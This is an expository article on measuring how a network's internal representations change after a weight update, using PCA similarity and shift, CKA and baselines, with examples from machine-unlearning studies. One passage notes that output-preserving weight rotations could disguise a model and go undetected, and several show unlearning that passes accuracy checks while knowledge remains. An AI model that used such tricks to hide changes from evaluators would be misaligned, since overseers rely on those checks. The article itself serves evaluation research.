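# Comparing a neural network before and after a weight change: PCA similarity and shift, centred kernel alignment and Fisher information

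## Why compare a network's internal states

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or text, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a table of adjustable numbers, called weights, and usually applies a simple non-linear function to the result. Training sets the weights, but people often change them afterwards. A developer may fine-tune the model for a new task or try to remove something it learned, and anyone who downloads a model can also alter its weights.

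The usual way to judge a weight change is to count how many of the network's answers are still right. Researchers also compare the network's internal states before and after the change, because the count can be a poor measure of how much changed inside. A network can lose every correct answer even though almost all of its internal working is the same, and its internal states can change completely without affecting any answers.

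### Layers, activations and weight updates

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, describes a network as a chain of functions, one for each layer. A layer's activations are the numbers it produces for an input, one per unit (or neuron). For n inputs, a layer with p units produces an n-by-p activation matrix, with a row for each input and a column for each unit. The pattern in the whole matrix is the layer's representation of those inputs.

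Suppose a layer has two units, and four inputs produce the activations (3,0), (-3,0), (0,1) and (0,-1) there. The next layer is the last one and has to give these inputs the labels 1 to 4, in that order. It computes a score for each label as a weighted sum of the two activations and picks the label with the highest score. With the weights (1,0) for label 1, (-1,0) for label 2, (0,1) for label 3 and (0,-1) for label 4, it labels all four inputs correctly. For example, the first input gets the scores 3, -3, 0 and 0, so its label is 1, and the third gets 0, 0, 1 and -1, so its label is 3.

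A weight update is a table of changes added to a network's weights. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) write each layer's new weights as W + E, where W is the old weights and E is the update. Training computes E from gradients. A gradient lists, for every weight, how fast some quantity changes as that weight increases and the others stay fixed. In the example, the label-1 score of the first input is 3 times the first weight plus 0 times the second, so its gradient is (3, 0). Adding 0.1 to the first weight raises the score by 0.3, while adding 0.1 to the second leaves it unchanged. In ordinary training, the quantity is the loss, which measures how wrong the outputs are, and each step moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers it.

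To compare two versions of a network, researchers run the same set of inputs, called the probe set, through the original model and the changed model, and record the activation matrix of the same layer in each. Each row corresponds to the same input in both matrices, so any difference between matching rows comes from the weights.

Subtracting one table from the other is a reasonable way to compare outputs because, as Klabunde and colleagues point out, each output column has a fixed meaning, so the third number is the score for label 3 in both models. Subtraction is not enough for hidden units because their order is arbitrary, and two tables can differ in every entry even when the later layers can extract exactly the same information from both.

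### When only the last layer changes

Suppose an update reverses the sign of every weight in the example's last layer, so that E = -2W there and E = 0 everywhere else. The first input now scores -3, 3, 0 and 0 and gets label 2. The second gets label 1, and the third and fourth also swap labels, so accuracy falls from four out of four to none. The activations before the last layer are still (3,0), (-3,0), (0,1) and (0,-1), because the earlier layers haven't changed. Reversing the signs again would restore all four correct labels, but an observer who saw only the answers might well conclude that the network can no longer tell its inputs apart.

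Something similar happens in machine unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. Motives include privacy law, copyright and the removal of dangerous knowledge. The data whose influence should be removed form the forget set, and the rest of the training data form the retain set. The natural standard is the retrained model, which is trained from scratch on the retain set alone. Retraining a large model for every request costs too much, so developers instead adjust the original model's weights to try to approximate the retrained model. Evaluators mostly report accuracy on the forget set, which should fall, and accuracy on the retain set, which should not.

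A network can pass that test when only its last layer has changed. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) applied several unlearning methods to just the last layer of a ResNet-18 image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The original model recognised about 94% of test pictures from the class to be forgotten. One method, which trains the model to give random labels to the forget set, reduced that figure to zero. It kept 93.4% accuracy on the other classes, compared with 92.9% when it could change the whole network. Most of the other methods did about as well. The clearest exception, a method that uses no gradients, left 68% accuracy when three classes had to be forgotten, but it also failed at that task when it could change the whole network.

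In each of these last-layer runs, the earlier activations are identical to the original ones because only the last layer's weights change. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations to test what can be read from them, recognises the class in question 94% of the time from the original model's last hidden layer. It would do just as well after a last-layer update because its inputs would be the same.

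Gao and colleagues also derive the update for an idealised case. They assume that the activations of each class have collapsed onto a single point, the class average, and that unlearning doesn't move these points. If the method raises the loss on the forget set, the last-layer weights for the forgotten class end up pointing exactly opposite to the class average. This is the same sign reversal as in the four-input example, but it affects only one label.

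The retrained model also fails the probe test if "failing" means that the forgotten class remains readable. It has never seen the class and has zero accuracy on it, but a probe on its activations still reaches 77%, because features learned from the other nine classes happen to separate the tenth fairly well. A readable class is therefore weak evidence that a model remembers its training data. It is more informative to test whether the class is more readable than in a model that never had the data.

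*Layer Attack Unlearning* (2023) proposed changing only the classification layer as a practical unlearning method, on the grounds that this was faster and more accurate than changing all the layers. *Erase at the Core* (2026) argues that existing methods often achieve forgetting in the output scores but fail to alter the internal representations.

Xu and colleagues explain in general terms why outputs are easily disrupted. For a small update, the change in an answer's log-probability is roughly the gradient times the update, summed over the weights. Weights near the output act directly on the scores, so a minor change there can dominate the sum and ruin accuracy while the deeper layers hardly change. When an update is spread over many layers, the change in one layer feeds into the change in the next, and the combined terms can accumulate.

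One way to find out which of these has happened is relearning, which means training the network briefly again to test whether the lost performance returns. The resulting network is called the restored model, and unlearned language models often recover most of what they seemed to have lost. But relearning takes time and data, and its result depends on both, so it would be useful to see the difference in the activations first.

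### When the answers stay and the inside changes

In the reverse case, the four activation points of the example rotate 90 degrees anticlockwise to (0,3), (0,-3), (-1,0) and (1,0). This rotation, called change A, makes every label wrong if the last layer stays the same. But if the last layer's four weight vectors rotate by the same angle, every score returns to its old value, and no test on the outputs can detect any difference.

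Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) note in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that multiplying the activations X by any invertible matrix A, such as a rotation, and the next layer's weights W by its inverse leaves the product unchanged: (XA)(A⁻¹W) = XW.

In many networks it is not possible to rotate a hidden layer freely just by changing the weights before it, because the non-linear function acts on each unit separately and gets in the way. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, have a place where it works exactly. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, proved that all the activations passed between a transformer's blocks can undergo the same rotation Q without any effect on the output. The steps are these:

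- Multiply the first table of weights, which turns words into numbers, by Q, so that every activation vector enters the network already rotated.
- Multiply each block's input weights by the inverse of Q. The rotation cancels before the non-linear step, which therefore sees its usual numbers.
- Multiply each block's output weights by Q, so that what the block adds is rotated like everything else.
- Cancel the rotation once more in the final layer.

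Between blocks the network rescales each activation vector by its length, which a rotation doesn't change. Some transformers use a different rescaling, LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average over the units. This subtraction breaks the symmetry, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out, because it treats one direction in activation space differently from the rest. Ashkboos and colleagues avoid this problem by first moving the subtraction into the neighbouring weights. They did this to compress models, but the same method could also disguise one. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) proves that rotated weights give identical outputs and notes that such changes can generally go undetected.

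A rotation keeps the arrangement of the points intact, but Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) changed the arrangement itself in *Not all solutions are created equal*. They trained a small network with 1,024 hidden units on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and then reshaped its hidden activations for 1,024 of the training images until the activation matrix, drawn as a picture, resembled two elephants. A constraint in the optimisation kept the predicted label of every training image unchanged. This shows that correct answers put very little restriction on what a hidden layer looks like.

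This result took deliberate effort, and we should not expect it from ordinary training. For two-layer linear networks, Braun and colleagues show that the solutions most robust to random noise in their weights all share one pattern of similarities among inputs, which the training data completely determine. They suggest that ordinary training favours solutions of roughly this kind. If so, trained networks will vary less in their internal states than the mathematics allows, but how much less must be found by experiment.

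Two networks can have nearly identical outputs but dissimilar representations, even in the last hidden layer. For a broad class of models that includes language models, two networks with identical output probabilities on all inputs have final representations that differ only by an invertible linear map, provided that the representations use all the available dimensions. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved that a very close match does not guarantee this. They construct pairs of models whose activations form the same clusters in a different arrangement. As the last-layer weights grow, both models become almost certain of the same answers and their output probabilities converge, but the activations do not change and no linear map connects them. Models trained on CIFAR-10 similarly performed well but had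 dissimilar representations. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) draws a practical consequence for distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher": the student can match the teacher's predictions and still lose concepts that a linear probe could read from the teacher.

### Three changes to one layer

The last two changes to the four-input example are B, which adds (5,0) to every activation vector, and C, which sets the second coordinate of every vector to zero.

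| Input | Original | Change A | Change B | Change C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3,0) | (0,3) | (8,0) | (3,0) |
| 2 | (-3,0) | (0,-3) | (2,0) | (-3,0) |
| 3 | (0,1) | (-1,0) | (5,1) | (0,0) |
| 4 | (0,-1) | (1,0) | (5,-1) | (0,0) |
| Right answers with the old last layer | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2, and two ties |

The network loses the most under C and the least under A, which is the reverse of the ranking in the bottom row. A new last layer can undo A completely by rotating its weights, and it can undo B by subtracting 5 from the score for label 1 and adding 5 to the score for label 2. Nothing after this layer can undo C, because the layer now produces the same pair of numbers for the third and fourth inputs. Further training could restore the distinction only by changing this layer or an earlier one. The earlier layers may still distinguish the two inputs.

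Detecting such differences without knowing what the change was requires two quantities from geometry, the dot product and the cosine. The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. For (3,0) and (-3,0) it is -9, and for (3,0) and (0,1) it is 0. Dividing it by the product of the vectors' lengths gives the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and -1 for opposite directions.

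Principal components describe how a cloud of points spreads once the average has been subtracted from every point. The first principal component, PC1, is the direction along which the points vary most, and the second, PC2, is the direction at right angles to PC1 along which they vary most. In the original example, PC1 is horizontal, where the points reach from -3 to 3, and PC2 is vertical, where they reach only from -1 to 1. When Kornblith and colleagues trained two networks of the same design from different random starting weights, the first two principal components of an intermediate layer arranged the test images in similar ways, so these directions are not just accidents of training.

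Xu and colleagues combined three kinds of measurement in their study of unlearned language models. PCA similarity tracks the main direction of a layer's activations, and PCA shift tracks the position of their average. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses dot products to compute the similarities among the inputs in each model, then compares the pattern of similarities between the two models. Fisher information uses gradients to estimate how strongly the output probabilities respond to small changes in the weights.

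## Choosing the reference, the inputs and the layers

A similarity score of 0.9 between two versions of a network is hard to interpret unless you know which versions they were, which inputs they received and which layer the activations came from. Researchers have to choose all three before they compute anything. The reference and inputs matter just as much for Fisher information.

### The reference model

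The original model is the easiest reference to obtain, because whoever changed the weights already had it. Comparing the changed model with the original shows how much each layer changed, but not whether the change was the right one. For example, a model should differ from the original on the forget set after successful unlearning, but it would also differ if unlearning had ruined it.

A retrained model helps to separate these cases, since good unlearning should move a network away from the original and towards the retrained model. *AI Engram* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) therefore plots each unlearned image classifier by its CKA similarity to the original on the horizontal axis and to the retrained model on the vertical, so a good method lands at the top left. Retraining is practical for small image classifiers. It is also practical for a language model that picked up the unwanted data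 during fine-tuning, because developers only have to repeat the fine-tuning. For their language-model experiments, Kwon and colleagues fine-tuned the original model on all of TOFU, a benchmark of invented facts, and the reference model on only the 90% that was meant to stay.

A restored model shows whether further training can undo the change. Xu and colleagues compare the original, unlearned and relearned models layer by layer. If a layer moves away from the original during unlearning and returns after brief training, it probably kept most of what it had encoded. The result depends on the relearning data, so a test with only a small sample of unrelated text could make recoverable knowledge look erased. After 100 unlearning requests, the accuracy of Yi-6B, one of their language models, fell from 79% to 0% on the forget set. Relearning on a tenth of the forget set brought it back to 67%. The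 same amount of retain-set or unrelated text left it below 0.1%, but ten times as much retain-set text brought it to 76%, and ten times as much unrelated text brought it to 66%.

### The probe set

If the probe set for the earlier four-input example contained only the first two inputs, comparing activations would show no difference between the models before and after change C, the most damaging of the three. Change C leaves the activations for the first two inputs at (3,0) and (-3,0) and affects only the third and fourth inputs.

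A probe set has to include data that the change should affect. Data that should be unaffected and unrelated data are also worth running, each as a separate probe set. Xu and colleagues do this to distinguish targeted unlearning from general damage. One of their measures, the mean PCA distance, is how far a layer's average activation moves in the plane of the original model's first two principal components, averaged over layers. They applied gradient ascent, which trains the model to do worse on the forget set, to Yi-6B at a high learning rate. The distance was 133 on the forget set and 121 on the retain set, and accuracy fell to about zero on both. A more selective method, which updates only the most influential weights, gave distances of 26 on the forget set and 8 on the retain set. Its accuracy fell by 51 percentage points on the forget set and by 14 on the retain set. Gradient ascent had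 damaged the model generally, but its forget-set distance alone could be mistaken for a sign of more thorough unlearning.

Unrelated data are useful because the retain set often resembles the forget set. In this study's simpler tasks, the forget set consisted of scientific abstracts and computer code, and the retain set came from the same domain, so damage to everyday language might not show up in either. Mixing all three kinds of data into one probe set would make it harder to compare how the weight change affects each, and the first principal component might then mainly separate code from prose.

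Wider layers need more inputs. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that CKA gives even unrelated representations a positive score, which grows with the number of units per input. For random activations that spread equally in all directions, two unrelated layers of p units score roughly p/(n + p) on n inputs. With 4,096 units and 1,024 inputs that is 0.8, and with ten times as many inputs as units it is 0.09. Real activations usually concentrate in far fewer directions than there are units, so the problem is often milder. Several times as many inputs as units is still a sensible target, provided that the inputs differ in more than small details, since a thousand variations on ten sentences add little to the original ten.

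Both models must receive the same fixed text, including instructions and formatting, so that they process identical tokens (words or pieces of words). If activations are recorded while each model writes its own answer, the two matrices describe different texts, and their difference mixes the effect of the words with the effect of the weights. This is easy to overlook when testing prompts. Xu and colleagues report a mean PCA distance of 31.7 for an unlearned model on the original prompts and 29.1 on paraphrased ones, with accuracy close to zero in both cases. Unless the original model also runs on the paraphrases, the wording alone could explain a difference of that size.

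### Tokens, layers and precision

A text of 200 tokens produces 200 activation vectors in every layer, and there are three common ways to turn them into rows of the activation matrix.

| Rows | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Last token only | In most language models it is the only token that can draw on the whole text, and the next word is predicted from it | Depends heavily on how the text happens to end |
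| Average over tokens | One fairly steady row per text | Dilutes a change that affects only a name or a date |
| Every token | Keeps all the detail | Rows from one text resemble each other, and long texts count for more |

Gröger and colleagues average over tokens for language models. *CKA Deep Dive* (2026), which documents a program that compares edited image transformers, does the same, so that each image gives one row. The program's code accepts activations stored with either images or tokens as the first dimension. Confusing the two layouts would average over images instead of tokens. Averages should leave out padding, the dummy tokens that bring texts to equal length.

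In their definitions, Xu and colleagues take the mean over the rows of each layer's activation matrix, but do not specify whether a row is a token or a whole text. The two interpretations can give different distances for the same pair of models.

The next choice is where in the network to record. A transformer passes a running total, called the residual stream, from block to block, and each block adds to it. If only block 3's weights change, the stream usually still differs at block 20. Recording only what each block adds makes it easier to find where the change begins, although an untouched block can also add something different when its input has changed. The term "block output" is ambiguous, because in much common software it means the running total rather than what the block adds.

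Scores for each layer are more informative than their average. If one layer out of 32 falls to a similarity of 0.2 and the others stay at 1, the average is still 0.975. An average would also hide the kind of pattern Xu and colleagues found after a single unlearning request, where PCA similarity dipped slightly in the early and final layers. Averages are useful for comparing many models if the separate scores are reported too.

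Numerical precision matters most when the change is small. The 16-bit format bfloat16 keeps only two or three significant digits, so both models should run in the same format, and it is safer to compute the scores in 32 bits or more. Rounding the weights more coarsely can move activations noticeably. When Xu and colleagues rounded an unlearned Yi-6B to 4 bits, its mean PCA distance from the original rose from 31.66 to 32.21. That rise of 0.55 is slightly more than the 0.51 that unlearning moved the same model on another dataset, TOFU, at a low learning rate.

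### What "no change" looks like

PCA distances are not comparable across models. Xu and colleagues applied gradient ascent at the same learning rate to two other language models. Llama-3-8B-Instruct lost almost all its accuracy on the forget set at a mean PCA distance of 1.79, while Qwen3-14B still had 75% at a distance of 25.88. No fixed distance threshold could classify both models correctly. CKA has a fixed range, but whether 0.95 is low still depends on the model and the kind of training.

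One baseline is harmless fine-tuning, in which the researcher trains the original model on ordinary data for the same number of steps and at the same learning rate as the change being studied. The researcher checks that the weights moved about as far, then computes the same scores. Suppose an unlearned model has a CKA of 0.97 with the original on the forget set. If harmless fine-tuning also gives 0.97, the score is no evidence that unlearning did anything specific to that data.

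Repeating the change with other random seeds shows how much the score varies by chance. Xu and colleagues used four seeds and also shuffled the order of the unlearning requests. The distance of 133 mentioned above had a standard deviation of 46. At two lower learning rates, the restored models ended at average distances of 1.37 and 2.11, with 95% confidence intervals from 0.19 to 2.55 and from -0.15 to 4.37. The first interval lies inside the second, which includes negative distances even though a distance can't be negative. Four runs are enough to distinguish a distance of 133 from one of about 2, but not to tell which of the two lower learning rates gave better recovery.

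Comparisons with a retrained model need a different baseline. Two networks trained on the same data from different seeds don't have identical representations, so a CKA of 1 between an unlearned and a retrained model is an unfair target. Kwon and colleagues measure CKA between models retrained from different seeds and use the result, which is below 1, as a realistic ceiling.

They do the same for a score based on accuracy. To compute it, they take a model's accuracy gap to the retrained model on the forget, retain and test data, subtract each gap from 1 and multiply the results. On CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes, retrained models with different seeds score 0.985 against each other, and one setting of the paper's own unlearning method scores 0.988. The remaining gap is too small for this score to measure, so the higher value can't mean that the method beats retraining.

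Kwon and colleagues also compare original models trained from different seeds, rather than comparing each with itself. The similarity between these models is probably too low to use as a "no change" baseline when comparing a changed model with its original, because a few steps of fine-tuning from the same weights can leave two networks much more alike than separate training would. The similarity between a model and a harmlessly fine-tuned copy is a better baseline for that comparison.

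### Shuffled pairings

At the other end of the scale, a baseline should show what score two unrelated representations would get. Gröger and colleagues estimate it by breaking the link between the inputs of the two models:

- Compute the score with the rows correctly paired.
- Shuffle the rows of one matrix, so that the row for one input now lines up with the row for another, and compute the score again. Repeat this 200 times with new shuffles.
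- Sort all 201 scores and take the 191st from the bottom as the threshold t. Unrelated representations exceed it at most 5% of the time.
- Convert the correctly paired score s into (s - t)/(1 - t), or into zero if s is below t.

If s is 0.9 and t is 0.8, the calibrated score is 0.5, while a perfect score stays at 1. The four-input example shows why this calibration fails with very few inputs. There are 24 ways to pair the four inputs with themselves. The correct pairing gives a CKA of 1, but so do three others, because swapping inputs 1 and 2, or 3 and 4, or both, leaves the pattern of similarities unchanged. Of the other 20 pairings, sixteen give 0.30 and four give 0.22. A perfect score comes up by chance one time in six, so no result could pass a 5% test.

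The permutation test assumes that the rows are interchangeable if there is no relationship. Tokens from the same text aren't interchangeable, so if the matrix has a row for every token, the shuffles need to keep each text's rows together. Using one row per text usually avoids the problem.

Searching over layers creates another bias. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Gröger and colleagues show that this maximum rises with the number of layers even for random data, and that calibrating each pair of layers separately doesn't remove this bias. They instead apply the same shuffle to all layers, record the maximum each time and calibrate against those maxima. They tested this on 204 pairs of language and vision models, a setting in which earlier work had found that representations become more alike as models improve. The correlation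 between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration. For a measure that only compares which inputs are nearest neighbours, it stayed near 0.85.

In a before-and-after comparison, layer 10 in one model corresponds to layer 10 in the other, so nobody needs to search for a match. But picking the layer with the lowest similarity and presenting it as the place where the change happened introduces the same bias as such a search. A fair baseline also uses the lowest-similarity layer from each harmless run.

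Shuffling only tests whether two representations are related at all. A fine-tuned model starts from the original model's weights, so it will nearly always pass. A calibrated score of 0.95 therefore can't be used to tell whether the layer changed more than it would under ordinary training.

### What to state with a score

To make a score reproducible, its authors should state:

- the exact versions of both models and, for a restored model, the relearning data, their amount and the learning rate;
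- the source and size of each probe set, whether training or unlearning used the same examples, and the full text given to the models, including instructions and formatting;
- what one row of the activation matrix stands for, and how the code treats padding;
- the layers, their width and the exact recording point, with separate scores beside any average;
- the number format of the weights, the activations and the calculation;
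- the scores from harmless fine-tuning, with its data, steps and learning rate;
- the number of seeds, what varied between them and the spread of the results;
- the number of shuffles, the threshold they gave and any search over layers;
- the version of the code that produced the scores.

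## Principal components: change of direction and shift of the average

Principal component analysis (PCA) similarity tracks a layer's main direction, and PCA shift tracks its average. Both take little compute and are easy to plot, but they leave out most of what a layer contains, and some quirks of PCA can produce readings that look like real changes.

### The calculation

PCA starts from the covariance matrix, which is p-by-p for a layer of p units. It is calculated after subtracting the average activation vector from every row of the activation matrix. The entry for units j and k is the average product of their centred activations, so the diagonal holds each unit's variance. The principal components are the eigenvectors of this matrix, the directions that it scales without rotating. The scaling factor, or eigenvalue, equals the variance along that direction. PC1 has the largest eigenvalue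 and PC2 the next largest.

For one layer, the procedure is as follows:

1. Fit PCA to the original model's activations and keep PC1 and PC2 as vectors of length 1, here c₁ and c₂.
2. Fit PCA separately to the changed model's activations on the same inputs and keep its PC1, here c₁′.
3. Take the cosine of the angle between c₁ and c₁′.
4. Average the rows of each activation matrix, which gives m for the original model and m′ for the changed one. Project both averages on c₁ and c₂ by taking dot products.
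5. Subtract the original projections from the changed ones and compute the length of the result.

Repeating this for all L layers and averaging the lengths gives the mean PCA distance. In symbols, the definitions of Xu and colleagues amount to:

- PCA similarity = c₁ · c₁′ / (‖c₁‖ ‖c₁′‖)
- PCA shift = (d₁, d₂), where d₁ = m′ · c₁ − m · c₁ and d₂ = m′ · c₂ − m · c₂
- mean PCA distance = (1/L) × the sum of √(d₁² + d₂²) over the layers

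The plots show one point per layer for each model. The horizontal coordinate is the movement along PC1, but the vertical coordinate is the position along PC2. The original model's points therefore lie at different heights, and only the distance between a layer's two points matters.

The averages in step 4 must come from the activations as recorded. Many PCA programs subtract the average automatically. If a program centres each model's activations on their own average, both averages become zero and so does every shift.

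The four-input example gives these results:

| | Original | Change A (rotation) | Change B (adds (5,0)) | Change C (second coordinate set to 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average activation | (0,0) | (0,0) | (5,0) | (0,0) |
| Horizontal and vertical variance | 4.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 4.5 | 4.5 and 0.5 | 4.5 and 0 |
| PCA similarity to the original | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Length of the PCA shift | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

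Only A changes the similarity, and only B changes the shift. C changes neither, because it flattens the cloud without turning its longest direction or moving its centre, yet it is the only change that no later layer can undo. A gives the lowest possible similarity, the value for perpendicular directions, although a new last layer could repair it completely. Therefore, neither a low similarity nor a perfect reading on both measures shows whether a layer has lost information.

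### Spurious forgetting

Xu and colleagues credit both measures to Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. In continual learning, a model learns one task after another and often gets worse at the earlier ones. Zheng, Cai and colleagues study cases where performance falls but the underlying knowledge remains, which they call spurious forgetting.

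Zheng and colleagues invented 200,000 people, each with six attributes such as a birthday, a university and an employer, so that they could control which facts the model learned. They first trained a randomly initialised language model on the biographies of 100,000 of these people. They then trained it to answer questions about people from this group (Task 0), which required it to learn a new format but no new facts. Task 1 used the same kind of question about 20,000 people whose biographies the model had not been trained on, so it had to learn new facts.

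Within the first 150 training steps of Task 1, accuracy on Task 0 fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. Zheng and colleagues took saved copies of the model from throughout training, trained each one for a single pass on half of the Task 0 data, and tested it on the other half. The two halves didn't overlap, so a model that had lost the tested facts could not have relearned them from this training. Copies from the first 150 steps recovered to nearly 100%, and the copy from the end of Task 1 recovered to 96%. The recovery test was also stricter, because it required the whole answer to be right, while the figures for the fall counted only the first token.

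Zheng and colleagues used principal components to measure how the activations moved over four stretches of training: all of Task 0, steps 100 to 150 of Task 1, step 200 to the end of Task 1, and Task 1 as a whole. The activations shifted clearly along the earlier PC1 in the first three stretches but hardly at all over Task 1 as a whole. They conclude that the shifts from the early and late phases of Task 1 cancelled each other out, perhaps because both tasks move the model towards answering questions.

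Comparing only two versions of a model can mislead. Between the start and end of Task 1, PC1 showed almost no change, yet first-token accuracy on Task 0 fell from nearly 100% to about 20%. The shift was clear between steps 100 and 150, even though nearly all the knowledge was recoverable. Copies saved partway through training can reveal shifts that later cancel out, if whoever changed the weights kept them. The evidence for the cancellation consists of plots that readers must judge by eye, and the separate stretches leave out the first 100 steps of Task 1. The recovery test is much stronger evidence that the knowledge survived.

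The shifts seemed to begin in the bottom layers, nearest the input, and spread upwards. The weight updates also suggested that these layers mattered. The first 150 steps of Task 1 changed the weights in much the same directions as Task 0 had, but later steps changed the bottom layers in very different directions. Zheng and colleagues therefore froze the bottom layers during Task 1. Accuracy on Task 0 rose from 11% to as much as 44%, while accuracy on Task 1 stayed above 99%. Mixing in a stored fifth of the old data worked better, with 77% accuracy on Task 0, so freezing solved only part of the problem.

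The study also offers a theory of why the knowledge survives. Suppose that a layer multiplies its input x by weights W, and that an update E satisfies WᵀE = 0, where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped. The dot product of any old output Wx with any added vector Ex′ is then xᵀWᵀEx′ = 0. Everything the update adds is therefore at right angles to every old output, and the old output remains intact as a component of the new one. For a stack of layers, the study claims that the shift stays nearly perpendicular to PC1. Its proof doesn't establish this, because the bound on the shift along PC1 is no smaller than the bound on the shift's entire length, and so would hold for a shift in any direction.

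Zheng and colleagues also define the shift differently from Xu and colleagues. Zheng and colleagues centre the activations and plot each input, with PC1 of the earlier model on the vertical axis and the difference between the two models' average activations on the horizontal axis. Xu and colleagues put PC1 on the horizontal axis and PC2 on the vertical, and plot one average per layer instead of the many inputs. Suppose a layer has three units, its first two components lie along units 1 and 2, and the average moves by 5 along unit 3. Zheng and colleagues' plot shows a movement of 5 if its horizontal axis points from the old average to the new one, while Xu and colleagues' measure gives a distance of zero. If forgetting does move activations at right angles to PC1, as the theory holds, Xu and colleagues' measure captures only the part of that movement that lies along PC2.

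### The sign of a component

A principal component is a line, and either of the two unit vectors along it can represent it. For the original cloud in the four-input example, one program may return (1,0) as PC1 and another (-1,0), giving a cosine of -1 although the model is the same. Because the sign is arbitrary, values near -1 can't establish the "direction flip" that Xu and colleagues take them to show. Even if an update multiplied every activation by -1, the cloud would occupy the same four points and PC1 would be the same line, so the cosine could be 1 or -1.

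Arbitrary signs cause the most error when similarities are averaged. If two layers are unchanged but the program reverses one of the vectors, their similarities are 1 and -1 and the average is 0, which looks like a thorough reorganisation. Taking the absolute value of the cosine fixes this, giving a scale from 0 to 1. Mean PCA distance doesn't need this correction because it squares both coordinates.

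We can check for a real reversal by centring each model's activations, projecting both sets on the original PC1, and correlating the two lists of projections across inputs. If input 1's projection goes from 3 to -3 and input 2's from -3 to 3, the correlation is negative whichever sign the program gave c₁.

### Two directions of similar variance

Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated units with variances 1.05 and 1, so PC1 lies along the first unit. An update then makes them slightly correlated, with a covariance of 0.05. PC1 turns by an angle θ with tan 2θ = 2 × 0.05 / (1.05 − 1) = 2, or about 32 degrees, and PCA similarity drops to 0.85. If the variances had been 2 and 1, the same update would have turned PC1 by only about 3 degrees, for a similarity of 0.999. In the first case the variance is almost the same in every direction, so a small change in covariance can noticeably change which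 direction has the most. If the variances had been exactly equal, PC1 would not have been defined before the update.

The Davis–Kahan theorem of 1970 limits how far a component can turn. The most convenient form for this purpose comes from Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*. For PC1 it is

sin θ ≤ 2‖D‖ / (λ₁ − λ₂),

where λ₁ and λ₂ are the original variances along PC1 and PC2, D is the change in the covariance matrix, and ‖D‖ is the most that D can stretch any vector of length 1. In the example ‖D‖ is 0.05. With variances of 2 and 1, the sine is at most 0.1 and the angle at most about 6 degrees, roughly twice the true value. With 1.05 and 1, the right-hand side is 2, and since no sine exceeds 1, the theorem gives no protection. The usual statement of the theorem has no factor of 2, but it measures the gap between one matrix's eigenvalues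 and the other's. The version by Yu and colleagues needs only the gap in the original model, which an evaluator can check before any weights change.

The bound guarantees that PC1's direction is stable when the gap is large compared with the change, but it doesn't imply that PC1 will turn when the gap is small. For example, if an update adds 0.05 to both variances and leaves the units uncorrelated, PC1 keeps its direction.

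Both studies of language models rely on the theorem. Zheng and colleagues state the condition that the gap must not be too small. Xu and colleagues include the gap in their formula for a single layer but omit it from their formula for the average over layers, which depends only on the size of the changes. This omission would be harmless if all layers had similar gaps. Otherwise, one layer with a nearly round cloud can lower the average after a trivial update.

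An evaluator should therefore report λ₁ and λ₂ next to each similarity. It is also useful to split the probe set into random halves, fit PC1 to the original model's activations on each half, and compare the two directions. If their cosine is 0.85 without any weight change, a before-and-after similarity of 0.85 is not evidence that the weight change rotated PC1.

When PC1 is unstable, it is better to compare the subspaces (planes or higher-dimensional spaces) that several components span. If the columns of V and V′ are the first d components of each model, the singular values of the d-by-d matrix VᵀV′ are the cosines of the principal angles between the two subspaces. These values don't depend on the order or signs of the components, and for d = 1 the only singular value is the absolute cosine. A lemma in *Robust and Differentially Private Principal Component Analysis* (2025) gives the matching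 bound: the sine of the largest angle is at most 2‖D‖ divided by the gap between component d and component d + 1.

If the example had a third unit with variance 0.1, the correlation between the first two units would still turn PC1 by 32 degrees, but the plane of PC1 and PC2 wouldn't move. A correlation of the same size between the second and third units would tilt the plane by about 3 degrees, and the bound is just over 6 degrees. It is best to keep only the components before a sharp drop in the original variances, and the evaluator should choose this cutoff before looking at the changed model. Including too many components hides real changes. When d equals the number of units, the subspace is the whole space and every angle is zero, even for change A.

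### Distances have units

If we multiply all of a layer's activations by 10 and divide the next layer's weights by 10, the network computes exactly what it did before, but the shift for change B rises from 5 to 50. Mean PCA distance therefore also depends on scale, which helps to explain why no single threshold worked across the unlearned language models in the previous section. Within one model, if activations in the late layers are 50 times as large as in the early ones, the average over layers mostly describes the late layers.

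Dividing the shift by the original spread makes it independent of the activations' scale. One version divides each coordinate by the original standard deviation along its component, which gives √(d₁²/λ₁ + d₂²/λ₂). Change B then has a distance of 5/√4.5, or about 2.4 standard deviations. This version gives extra weight to movement along PC2, where the spread is smaller. Dividing the whole length by the square root of the total variance avoids this extra weight and gives 2.2 here. Either version is acceptable if it is named in the report. A rescaled distance still needs to be compared with the harmless fine-tuning baseline.

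### A few very large activations

Rescaling fails when a few values determine the spread, which is common in language models. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that at most four of the roughly 40,000 activations that a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B produces for a short sentence are extremely large. The largest is about 2,000, while the median is 0.2. The extreme activations always occur in the same two units, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. They appear suddenly in layer 2 and keep nearly the same values until layer 30.

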